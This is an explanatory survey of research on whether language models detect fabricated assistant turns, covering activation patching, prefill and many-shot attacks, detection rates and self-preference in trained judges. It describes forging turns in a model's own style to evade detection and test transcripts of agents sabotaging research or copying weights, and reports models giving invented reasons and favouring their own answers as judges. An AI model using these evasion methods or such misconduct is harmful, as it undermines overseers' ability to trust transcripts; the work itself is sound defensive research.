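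The experiment was designed to find out what the model's answer depends on, not how accurate it is. Every reply was forced, so the results don't include a false positive rate. Lindsey also used only one wording of the question, and it suggests an accident, so a model might disown an unusual word it had chosen. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes replications of a different Lindsey experiment, in which a model has to say whether someone has planted a concept in its activations. Open models could sometimes do this, but they often named the wrong concept. As with Claude's invented reasons, a model may be right that something happened but wrong about the details.

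### Comparing a reply with the planned topic

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. Their test relies on chat models often settling on a topic before they write anything. They gave Llama eight open requests, such as to think of a food, a sport or a philosopher, and collected 50 answers to each. For all eight requests, the chat version repeated its most common topic more often than the base version did and mentioned fewer topics overall. The chat version's entropy also rose when they started its answer with a different topic.

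The researchers paired each open request with a specific one of the same length, such as "Think of a food" with "Describe haggis". They told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. Llama had to finish the answer, analyze it for signs of prefill and give a verdict.

As a model reads, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, the keys determine how much each earlier token matters, and the values supply information from it. The researchers replaced the keys and values at the user's tokens with those that Llama had computed for the paired request, a technique called patching. The visible text stayed the same, but Llama's later computations drew on information from a different request.

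To create a false alarm, the researchers let Llama choose its own food and then patched in the keys and values from "Describe haggis". Llama reported that its answer had been prefilled. This worked for all eight topics, counting a topic as a success if the patch worked at any of the points where they tried it. It worked for five of the eight when they applied the patch from the first generated token.

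The researchers also tested whether a patch could suppress a correct detection. They began Llama's answer to "Think of a food" with "Haggis is", which Llama recognized as a prefill when there was no patch. It no longer recognized the prefill when they patched in the keys and values from "Describe haggis", so that the stored topic matched the answer. They ran this test on the five topics where Llama reliably detected short prefills: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Before the patch, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterward, the probability was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

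These results are good evidence that the verdict depends on a comparison between the topic stored at the user's tokens and the topic of the reply. But they come from one model and a few simple requests, and the second test left out the three topics where detection was already unreliable.

The patch worked even when the researchers applied it after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyze it. Llama therefore makes the comparison when it judges the answer, rather than retrieving a judgment it made while writing. If nobody asks about it, a foreign sentence could stay in a model's history through a long conversation without the model ever making this comparison.

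The late patch also casts doubt on whether the reasons Llama gives explain its verdicts. The instructions asked it to look for unnatural phrasing and changes of style, and in a sample transcript with a different request, it justified its verdict by calling the first sentence "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But in the patching tests, a late patch reverses the verdict without changing a word of the answer, so style can't explain the reversal.

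### Implicit and explicit recognition

A model's lower entropy on its own text is implicit recognition, while its stated verdict is explicit recognition. Surprise helps control entropy, so Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether surprise also carries the information Llama uses for its verdict.

The researchers split the patch's effect into two parts, one within the directions where they had found Llama's records of surprise and entropy, and the other containing everything else. Adding only the surprise and entropy part didn't change the verdict, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect. Llama may still represent surprise in some form that the researchers didn't find. But the late patch also suggests that surprise doesn't explain the change in verdict, because it changes the verdict without altering the activations at the reply, including any record there of how surprising each word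 was.

Checking a reply against an intention also involves judging how likely the reply was, but the two mechanisms can give different results. A forged reply on the expected topic could contain many words to which Llama gives a low probability, which would raise its entropy but leave the topics matched. A reply in Llama's usual style on an unexpected topic could cause a mismatch even if no word after the first few was improbable.

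This split might reconcile two earlier findings. Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges prefer text with low perplexity, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity barely affects a model's claims of authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that both findings can hold if a model reacts to familiar text through one mechanism and answers questions about authorship through another. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by measuring preference, entropy and claims of authorship in the same model on the same texts.

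Other models also react to changes that they don't report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had planted a concept in its earlier activations, although its internal layers carried a signal that someone had. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its own opinion after an inserted turn without identifying the turn as foreign, and that it flagged only 9% to 35% of inserted opinions when asked. A "no" from a model is therefore weak evidence that the text had no effect on it. A monitoring program that reads activations or probabilities might detect changes that the model doesn't report.

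### Intentions in a re-read transcript

Both the forced-word test and the patching test found that a model draws on an earlier intention. This seems odd, since the model receives its past turns as text. A reader of Lindsey's study asked on LessWrong how a model could draw on its earlier activations if it processes each turn separately.

When a new request arrives, the model recomputes its earlier activations by processing the whole transcript, or the provider's software reloads stored results from processing the same text before. The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the model and the preceding text are the same, the activations at the user's question will match those from when the model first read it, apart from small rounding errors. A forged reply after the question can't change them, so the model can compare the reply with an accurate reconstruction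 of what it was about to say.

But this reconstruction exists whether or not the model ever replied. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude had written none of the reply, but reading the sentence was enough to produce an "intention" there, which Claude then used to judge the reply.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the limits of such reconstructions with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks a few questions before asking for the number. Suppose the software runs the game many times, at temperature 0 until that last question and at a higher temperature for the final answer. The model is in the same state in every game until it gives its final answer, yet it may name different numbers, so it can't have chosen those different numbers beforehand. Shkolnikov calls it an error to treat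 a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.

Sampling causes a similar problem for authorship. The transcript's only record of which token the software drew is the token itself, which a forger replaces. Even a perfect copy of the model's earlier activations would contain the probabilities but not which token was drawn.

If a reply matches a model's intention, that only means the model could easily have given it. Suppose a model asked to name a food says pizza 95% of the time and haggis 1% of the time. It will say haggis in about 100 of 10,000 genuine conversations. When it rereads one of those transcripts, haggis conflicts with its intention just as much as if an intruder had inserted the word. If an intruder replaces a genuine haggis with pizza, the forged reply matches the intention better than the original did.

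The comparison also assumes that the text before the reply is genuine. Asvin G. and Lindsey needed access to Llama's internals to patch it, but the keys and values they patched in came from an ordinary request. Someone who can edit the transcript can change the user's message from "Think of a food" to "Describe haggis" and add a reply about haggis, and the model will compute a matching intention without any patching. Similarly, changing the question above a genuine reply could make the model deny that it meant to write that reply. A company that moves an old conversation to a newer model has a related problem, because the new model will compute what it would have said itself, not what its predecessor intended.

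In the patching tests, the intention and the reply always differed in topic. It isn't clear whether the same comparison would detect a single changed fact or number in a reply that stays on topic. For example, if a customer has asked for a refund, "I have checked this customer's identity and approved the refund" is on topic whether or not the model checked anything.

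## Measured detection of fabricated assistant turns

Planting a concept or patching a topic can show what a model's verdict depends on, but not how often the model catches a fabrication. To measure this, Wang and colleagues inserted text under a model's name into thousands of transcripts. They recorded two outcomes, detection and resistance. A model detects the insertion if, when asked, it says someone inserted text into its turns. It resists if it steers away from what the inserted text implies, whether or not it reports the insertion. In the blockbuster example, a model that goes back to indie games has resisted, even if it still believes it wrote the turn that praised blockbusters.

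### Harmless questions with stable answers

A model that refuses to continue a plan to steal passwords may have recognized that it didn't write the plan, or it may refuse such plans whoever wrote them. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion by using questions with nothing at stake, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs on a balcony. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of these questions, with instructions to avoid politics, ethics, AI safety and anything with a factual answer. Removing near-duplicates left 1,527.

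GPT-5 then worded each question in seven ways. The researchers kept a question for a model only if it chose the same option all seven times, because an inserted opinion can only be out of character if the model has a settled opinion. Claude Opus 4.5 gave consistent answers to 652 questions, fewer than half. Eight models had enough stable answers for the main test: three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

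The researchers inserted unfinished reasoning, the start of an answer, or a whole past turn followed by a request for a final answer. Outsiders can't write Claude's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, after a marker that imitates the start of reasoning.

Each insertion argued either for or against the model's usual choice. In the main results, the tested model had written the insertions itself in a separate conversation, where the researchers told it which side to take. The fabricated turns were therefore off-policy only because of those instructions.

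After the model replied, the researchers sent another message explaining that someone might have inserted text into its turns. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. GPT-5 judged resistance by checking whether the model's final position still matched the inserted text. The researchers also asked the detection question about untouched transcripts to measure false positives.

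### What Claude Opus 4.5 detected

Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates of 9% to 35% are for insertions that opposed its preferences. An appendix confirms that the 9% rate is for whole past turns, which callers can still fabricate with current models. The table gives the detection rates and shows how they overlap with resistance. Its last column is the remainder after subtracting the first and third columns.

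| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted but not detected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Whole past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did not flag any untouched transcripts. If it saw one for each of its 652 stable questions, its actual false positive rate is probably below 0.5%. Its "not me" answers were therefore informative in this test, but rare.

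For whole past turns, these rates give a balanced accuracy of about 55%, close to Claude Opus 4.1's score in St. Amand and colleagues' most similar test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored this low because it accepted almost every turn as its own.

The 9% may overstate how often the model would detect fabricated turns in a real conversation. When the researchers asked about authorship, the model had already given its final answer, which often contradicted the fabricated turn. When they let the model explain its verdict, it cited such a contradiction in half of the past-turn cases it detected. A real conversation rarely returns to the same question, so this clue would usually be missing. For example, an inserted claim that the model had approved a refund might never come up again.

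Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Opus on partial insertions, detecting 89% of those in its reasoning and 66% of those at the start of its answer. It also wrongly flagged 4.0% of untouched transcripts in the past-turn test and 2.6% in the answer test. Gemini 3 Flash detected some insertions but wrongly flagged 7.9% of untouched transcripts in the reasoning test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek detected almost nothing. The comparison is loose because each model answered questions about its own set of stable preferences.

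Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models. The newer Claude models don't let callers write the start of the reply, so outside researchers can repeat only the past-turn test on them unchanged.

### Asking in a different way

The standard question was deliberately undemanding, and Wang and colleagues tried three others on Claude Opus 4.5. In one, they asked whether the model had written every word of its earlier turns, without mentioning insertion, and detection fell for all three kinds of text. In another, they let the model reason before it answered. In the third, they explained how prefill works and listed warning signs, such as unfamiliar phrasing or a conclusion the model wouldn't reach.

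Reasoning and detailed instructions both improved detection. For inserted reasoning that opposed the model's preference, letting the model reason first raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 96% in this comparison. The detection rate under the strongest prompting was 95%. For whole past turns, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to between 69% and 72%. This means the detection rate is about 40 percentage points higher than the false positive rate, so the model would still miss many fabricated turns or flag many genuine ones.

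The 95% figure may depend partly on how the researchers inserted the reasoning. In 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, the model mentioned an unusual structure, mainly the visible reasoning marker, which it rarely writes in casual conversation. But the untouched replies printed in the paper for this test contain the same marker. If all the untouched replies did, the marker can't have distinguished inserted reasoning from genuine reasoning, and the model's explanation was incomplete or wrong. Either way, the result may not carry over to hidden reasoning.

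Earlier tests on hidden reasoning were less encouraging. In 2025, researchers edited the reasoning of two open models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, while the models solved math problems. They told both models that half of the trials would contain edits. Even after large edits, the models reported a change less than half the time. When the researchers replaced one sentence with "I'm a pirate!", R1 noticed in 42% of cases and GPT OSS in 1.4%. When they only paraphrased a sentence, neither model did better than chance. Small edits may be hard to notice because reasoning is often repetitive and disjointed.

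Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a system prompt warning that some of its turns might not be its own. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, depending on the kind of insertion, and resistance by 17 to 45. But in the past-turn test, the warned model backed away from 12% of the answers it really had given, compared with 1% without the warning.

### Why style affects detection and preference affects resistance

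Across all models and insertions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). To find out what each depended on, the researchers had four other models reword the insertions, changing the style but keeping the position and arguments. The researchers then estimated how much a foreign style and an opposed preference each multiplied the odds of detection and of resistance, where a multiplier of 1 means no effect.

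| Model | Detection: foreign style | Detection: opposed preference | Resistance: foreign style | Resistance: opposed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

For the Claude models, style mattered much more for detection, and preference much more for resistance. (A second version of the analysis, which the researchers prefer, reduces the 1.6 for Opus to about 1.1.) Unlike the Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash was no better at detecting insertions when they were in a foreign style.

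The model can resist an inserted opinion just by answering the question as it normally would, without judging who wrote the earlier turn. If the insertion matches its usual answer, there is nothing to resist. A separate test on Claude Opus 4.5 supports this explanation. The more consistently the model had answered the seven versions of a question, the more often it resisted an opposing insertion, while its detection rate hardly changed. To detect an insertion, the model has to judge the source of the text, and it apparently treats unfamiliar wording as better evidence of a foreign source than an unexpected opinion. This is somewhat surprising, since in Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments on Llama a mismatch with the intended topic was enough to change the verdict.

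A model can resist a fabricated turn while claiming to have written it. In one transcript, the inserted turn stated a preference for an open-plan office. Claude Opus 4.5 then chose a private nook and explained that its "first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially". When it resisted a fabricated past turn, more than half of its replies didn't acknowledge that turn.

The gap between resistance and detection widened on more serious questions. The researchers repeated the test with 331 items about moral judgments and statements such as wanting more power. When they inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. The model objected to the inserted position but attributed it to a leading question or its own "overthinking", and almost never suggested that someone else had written the text.

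### Copying the model's style

If detection depends on style, a forger can evade it by imitating that style. The researchers tested this by showing each model five of its own genuine replies before it wrote the insertions. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates then fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of the answer, and from 9% to 0% for whole past turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for the start of the answer.

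The chance of detecting a whole fabricated turn therefore depends heavily on the forger's method. If the style multiplier for Claude Opus 4.5 applies equally to whole turns, detection rates would be about 30% for turns that another model reworded, 9% for turns that Opus wrote on instruction, and almost zero for turns that Opus wrote after seeing five of its own replies. Anyone who can read the conversation can easily get five replies. These rates are for the standard question, though, and a model that could reason first might catch more of the imitations.

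At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the insertions as pirate talk, as shouting in capital letters, or in "uwu", a cutesy internet dialect. Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 90% of each kind, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected nearly all of them. Gemma 3 27B detected 1% of the shouting and 96% of the uwu. Wang and colleagues conclude that models that seem unable to detect insertions will do so once the style is strange enough. This fits Gemma, but Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 missed more than 90% of even the uwu insertions.

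### Disowning harmful turns

The highest detection rate for a long, realistic transcript comes from Wang and colleagues, who used 500 transcripts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each, an AI agent commits serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research, copying a model's parameters to an outside server or reading data without permission. The researchers cut each transcript off before a late act of misconduct, let the tested model write the next message, and asked it whether the earlier assistant messages were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 said "not me" 88% of the time.

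This test has no control group because researchers can't easily get Claude Opus 4.5 to commit such acts, so they have no genuine transcripts of its misconduct to ask about. The model may have recognized text it didn't write, or it may deny any serious misconduct, including its own. A company investigating a deleted database would need to know which explanation is correct.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, provide evidence for the second explanation in smaller models. They tested ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. For each request, they forced the model's reply to begin with words chosen to make it comply, then let the model finish. They followed this with Lindsey's question about whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.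 They compared the answers with those the model gave about its natural replies to the same requests, using the formula

recognition gap = P(claims a natural reply) − P(claims a prefilled reply).

The main analysis covers only the requests where the forced opening changed whether the model refused. On average, the models described 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. Qwen3 14B described about 87% of its natural replies as intended, but still described 12.7% of the prefilled ones that way. This gap of 74.1 percentage points was the largest of any model. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

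But a natural reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal, and a successful prefill replaces it with harmful content. A model that stands by its refusals and disowns anything harmful would have a large recognition gap even if it couldn't tell who wrote what. Several of Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that this tendency accounts for much of the gap. When the models disowned a reply, the Llama models usually said it violated a policy, and the Gemma models usually blamed a failure of their safety protocols. The Qwen models most often said only that they hadn't intended it.

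The researchers also tried harmless openings unrelated to the request. The Qwen models' gaps fell to within 1 percentage point of zero, so those models were responding to harmful content, not to the insertion itself. The Gemma models' gaps were at least as large as before, so those models were responding to something else, perhaps the opening's irrelevance.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues disabled the models' ability to refuse. Earlier research had identified a direction in a chat model's activations that largely controls refusal. The researchers altered the weights of six models to remove this direction, and all six recognition gaps shrank to within 6 percentage points of zero. In the four smaller models, removing a random direction also closed part of the gap, so general damage to the model may explain some of the effect. Such damage explains little of the effect in Gemma 3 27B, where the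 gap averaged 17.6 points after removing random directions and was 2.4 points after removing the refusal direction.

The wording of the question also mattered. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, whether the reply was natural or prefilled. Qwen3 14B therefore said it hadn't intended most of its prefilled replies but denied that anyone had tampered with them. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did somewhat better on this question, with gaps of 24 and 27 points. Someone checking a transcript needs to know whether anyone tampered with it, and a model's statement that it didn't intend a reply is a poor substitute for that.

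### Ordinary work and conversation

Researchers can run proper controls with transcripts that contain no misconduct, because they can generate genuine ones. Wang and colleagues had six models produce three kinds of transcript. In one, the models fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The other two, harmless agent tasks and everyday chats, came from Petri, a tool in which another model plays the user. Each model then judged whether the assistant's side of a transcript was its own. The table shows the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across four wordings of the question.

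| Model | Programming | Other agent tasks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52–80% | 50–73% | 51–55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53–86% | 46–75% | 49–59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67–81% | 49–67% | 42–55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41–58% | 50–78% | 54–74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–57% | 47–53% | 50–51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48–52% | 50–52% | 44–61% |

The Claude models recognized their own programming work fairly well when asked the right question, but they scored close to chance on chats. GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on programming. No wording was best for every model. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason first raised its programming score from 54% to 78%, while the same change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 80% to 52%. Because so many combinations were tested, some of the high scores are probably partly due to luck. The Claude models also had an easier task, because the researchers removed transcripts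 by other Claude models when a Claude model was judging.

A model that scores well on programming transcripts may not be recognizing its own writing, because the transcripts also differ in how the agent calls tools, how long it runs and whether it solves the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim transcripts as their own when the fix worked. Gemini claimed one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had repaired a bug and rerun the tests, writing "I remember the whole thinking process." Wang and colleagues call this success bias, and the quality heuristic would predict it when a transcript shows whether the work succeeded.

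Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias. In the analysis of successful and failed fixes, it said "not me" about nearly every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones. It would have caught nearly every fabrication in that analysis, but its denials would have been almost no help in telling fabricated transcripts from genuine ones. The same bias would also produce a very high score on a test with no genuine transcripts, such as the misconduct test.

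Some transcripts also contained a clue added by Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, which was used to run these tests. When Inspect reloaded GPT-5.2's saved messages, it sometimes added a hidden tag containing an encoded message identifier. The tag wasn't visible in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the tested model received it. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly disowned one such transcript and gave the tag as a reason, saying it wouldn't put hidden tracking data in its replies. Removing the tags changed the model's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on programming, though the programming change amounts to only about four transcripts out of 47.

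A detector that relies on such tags can perform well in laboratory tests but fail against an intruder who edits a database directly without leaving a tag. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the raw requests that reach the model, because the on-screen transcript may be incomplete.

### One replaced turn in a fixed conversation

To compare models on the same transcripts, Wang and colleagues made 14 versions of each of 198 conversations from two public collections, for a total of 2,772 items. Two versions kept every turn original, and the other twelve replaced one assistant turn with text from another source. Fourteen models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a particular turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

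Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.80, so it gave a replaced turn a higher rating than an original one in about 80% of pairs. This figure excludes the easiest replacements, which came from unrelated conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66.

The original turns in this test came from the public collections, not from the model under test, so the model had to find the turn that didn't match the others. A model could do that without knowing anything about its own writing, so the test doesn't measure self-recognition. The same skill could be useful in a long conversation with many genuine turns and one forgery, but it would not help if the forger had replaced all the assistant's turns, or if there was only one.

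Three older OpenAI models scored below 0.5, which means they rated the replaced turns less suspicious than the originals. GPT-4.1 mini scored lowest, at 0.34. The replacements were often more polished, which may explain these scores. In one conversation about crime near an address in Virginia, the original assistant turns were short and casual, while the replacement was a formal list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the replacement 85 for suspicion because of the change in style, while GPT-4o mini rated it 10 because it was consistent and helpful.

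It made little difference which of six models wrote the replacement. Instructing a model to imitate another's style didn't help either, and for several of the tested models it made the replacement look slightly more suspicious. The five sample replies did succeed in the preference test, but there the tested model wrote the forgery itself and had real examples to copy, whereas here the forger had only an instruction to imitate another model.

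The researchers also asked the models which sentences someone had inserted. The models that were best at detecting fabrication were worst at this task. On F1, which penalizes both wrong and missed sentences, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.55. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that detecting a fabrication and locating it are separate abilities. A simpler explanation is the scoring method. The researchers had replaced the whole turn, so every sentence was a correct answer, and a model that listed more sentences would score higher even if it could not tell what was wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly listed one of the 13 sentences in the crime reply and no others, but scored only 0.14.

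### Detection without a prompt

All these tests involved asking the model about the source of its turns, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues also gave the fourteen models the same 2,772 items as ordinary conversations, each ending with a user message asking for more help, and instructed the models to continue naturally. Each model explicitly mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. Models were also about as likely to carry on without comment after a replaced turn as after an original one.

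*Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from March 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It described the ability as inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rarely spontaneous in normal conversation. Its four authors also worked on the later paper, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Models may fail to mention inserted turns partly because they are instructed to continue the conversation naturally, which gives them a reason not to question the transcript. But they failed to mention even absurd insertions. In one conversation, a user was upset about someone who denied the Holocaust, and the researchers replaced an assistant turn with an apology for not knowing about the software tool LangChain. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about the turn, it answered with 100% certainty that someone had inserted it. When they asked it only to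 continue, it gave the user sympathetic advice and ignored the apology.

The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one conversation, an inserted turn had the assistant boast about committing identity theft and other fraud. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to continue and said that the earlier replies were "not things I would actually say". In about 48% of its continuations of the misconduct transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 called the earlier actions wrong or warned the user about them, while most models did so less than 10% of the time. But a model can object to an action without denying that it was responsible, so this rate doesn't measure detection.

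An unnoticed fabrication can also influence what the model writes next. Claude Sonnet 4 had rated the formal reply about crime statistics 85 out of 100 for suspicion when asked. When it just continued that conversation, it wrote in the formal, structured style of the inserted reply instead of the casual style of the original turns, so anyone who later compared the two replies would find that their styles matched.

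## Training models to recognize their own text, and the side effects

The models in these tests were not specifically trained to spot fabricated turns. Developers could easily train them to do so, because they can generate any amount of text with their own models and know which model wrote it. Such training works to some extent, but it can also change how the model judges text, which matters if the same model grades answers or reviews its own work.

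### What a few hundred examples can teach

St. Amand and colleagues trained three open models on a few hundred examples each. Each example was a recognition question from one of their tests with its correct answer, and the examples were balanced between the model's own text and text by one other model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA of rank 32 trains a matrix B with 32 columns and a matrix A with 32 rows, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. B and A together have about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

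Each training run used one format and one subject. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on formats and subjects the model had not trained on.

| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New format (trained on chat)** | | | |
| Two texts in a user's message | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| One text in a user's message | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Two texts as assistant turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
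| One text as an assistant turn | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| **New subject (trained on two texts in a user's message)** | | | |
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Programming | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Safety-related requests | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| General chat | +15 | +30 | +18 |

Training on one format generally helped with the others. The average gain was smallest, about 6 points, for a single assistant turn, the format closest to checking a transcript. Even Qwen's 13-point gain would not make the check reliable. If Qwen started at chance, it might now catch half of the fabricated turns while flagging 24% of the genuine ones. The published gains exclude the format each model trained on, so training directly on single assistant turns might work better.

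St. Amand and colleagues describe transfer to programming as weaker than to other subjects. Llama and GPT-OSS either stayed the same or got worse at programming, while Qwen improved at it but declined on summaries and safety-related requests.

Part of Qwen's large gains may come from a change in which text it claims, with little change in how well it can tell the two writers apart. A gain of 56 points is possible only if Qwen was right at most 44% of the time before training, so it must usually have claimed the other model's chat replies. Its opponent in training was GPT-OSS 120B, which refuses most of the safety-related requests. If the tests also used GPT-OSS, the quality heuristic would have led Qwen to claim GPT-OSS's replies in chat and its own replies where GPT-OSS refused. A model that learned to reverse its choice would then gain on chat and lose on safety-related requests, as Qwen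 did.

### Reading authorship from activations

A model's activations can contain information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. In *Cognitive Surgery* (also circulated as *From Implicit to Explicit*), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's answers reflect this information without changing its parameters. They used three 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They showed each model one text at a time, asked whether it had written the text, and recorded its last-layer activations at the final token.

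They then used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to get 64 directions for the model's own texts and 64 for texts by another writer. For a new text with activations h, they calculated

E(own) = ‖Vₛᵀh‖ and E(other) = ‖Vₒᵀh‖,

where the columns of Vₛ and Vₒ are the two sets of directions. These numbers measure how much of h lies along each set. If E(own) was larger, the researchers counted the text as the model's own. They then pushed the activations toward the word for that answer, so the model's reply repeated the result of their calculation.

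Average accuracy rose from 39% to 83% for Qwen, from 49% to 66% for Llama and from 49% to 88% for DeepSeek. Accuracy depended heavily on who wrote the other text. Qwen scored 99.5% against people and 94% against ChatGPT, but 74% against DeepSeek and 66% against Llama. A forger who generates turns with another small open model would therefore be much harder to catch than one who writes them by hand. The researchers also report that directions calculated from ChatGPT's text alone still helped with text by other models. This is encouraging because a developer can't know in advance which model a forger will use.

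Zhou and colleagues believe the information is lost when the model converts its last activations into word probabilities, but this is doubtful. A model's vocabulary is much larger than its activation vector, so the conversion can preserve almost everything in the vector. More likely, the model never learned to use this information when it answers questions about authorship. Either way, a provider could do the calculation in a separate program and leave the model unchanged. It would first need to test the method on assistant turns, because Zhou and colleagues tested it on texts inside a prompt.

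### Training a model to ignore false turns

A developer could also train a model to resist fabricated turns without asking it to identify them. Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that fills a transcript with dozens of fabricated exchanges in which the assistant misbehaves, so that the model continues the pattern. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, some of them ordinary conversations. In the attack examples, the assistant insulted the user or answered harmful requests many times and then gave a proper reply. The researchers trained the model only on that last reply.

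After 48 fabricated exchanges full of insults, training raised the share of appropriate replies from 3% or 4% to 97% or 100%, depending on which of two models judged them. The trained model did nearly as well as the original on general tests, but the judges more often preferred the original's replies in long, ordinary conversations.

But the model learned from the examples how to reply, not how to tell who had written the earlier turns. It would have learned the same thing if it had written the insults itself. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between detection and resistance in untrained models, so better resistance doesn't imply better detection. The training also depends on the fabricated turns being visibly bad, so it gives a model no obvious reason to doubt a sentence like "I have checked this customer's identity and approved the refund."

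Ackerman and Panickssery also steered the model with the self-recognition direction from their earlier work, hoping that it would treat the fabricated turns as someone else's. The steering either had no effect on the attack or disrupted the model's normal processing along with it. They then added one artificial pattern to the activations for the user's tokens and another to those for the assistant's, and trained the model to repeat only the assistant's tokens. The model learned this perfectly, but the skill transferred only weakly to saying whether a marked text came from the user or the assistant, and not at all to refusing the harmful requests. A model may need separate training to act on information about who wrote each turn, even when that information is reliable.

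### Trained judges and their own answers

Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models fine-tuned to recognize their own summaries also preferred them more. St. Amand and colleagues found a similar pattern. When asked which of two texts was better, their trained models chose their own more often than before training, by a median of 25 percentage points. When the models judged one text at a time, their preference for their own text rose by 7 points.

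These figures have the same weakness as the 2024 result, because the trained models may have kept giving the digit they had learned. A ranking test avoids most of this problem because it requires a different kind of answer. St. Amand and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, each judge ranked answers from several models, including its own original version from before the recognition training. The researchers compared the average rank each judge gave its original version's answers before and after that training.

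After training on pairs of chat replies in a user's message, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts in a user's message produced gains of 0.14 and 0.37 places, respectively. The effect was weaker and less consistent after training on assistant turns or on other subjects. Training for transcript checking would use assistant turns, so it may have less of this side effect. However, the effect could also have been weaker because those formats taught the models less.

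After training, Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of its seven training conditions. But in the simpler preference tests, it chose its own text more often than before, by 31 points with two texts and 17 with one. The researchers suggest that the decline is noise, or that the smallest model had trouble applying a two-way choice to a ranking. The decline would also make sense if Llama had learned to give a certain digit rather than to prefer its own writing.

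The models with the largest gains in recognition also did not show the largest bias. GPT-OSS 20B barely improved on new formats but promoted its own answers the most, while Qwen improved far more in recognition and promoted its answers less. With only three models, this doesn't disprove a causal link, but it doesn't support a simple rule that better recognition means more bias.

A higher rank may not be a mistake, since GPT-OSS could have underrated its answers before training. St. Amand and colleagues did not check whether the new rankings were more or less accurate.

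### Claiming another model's text

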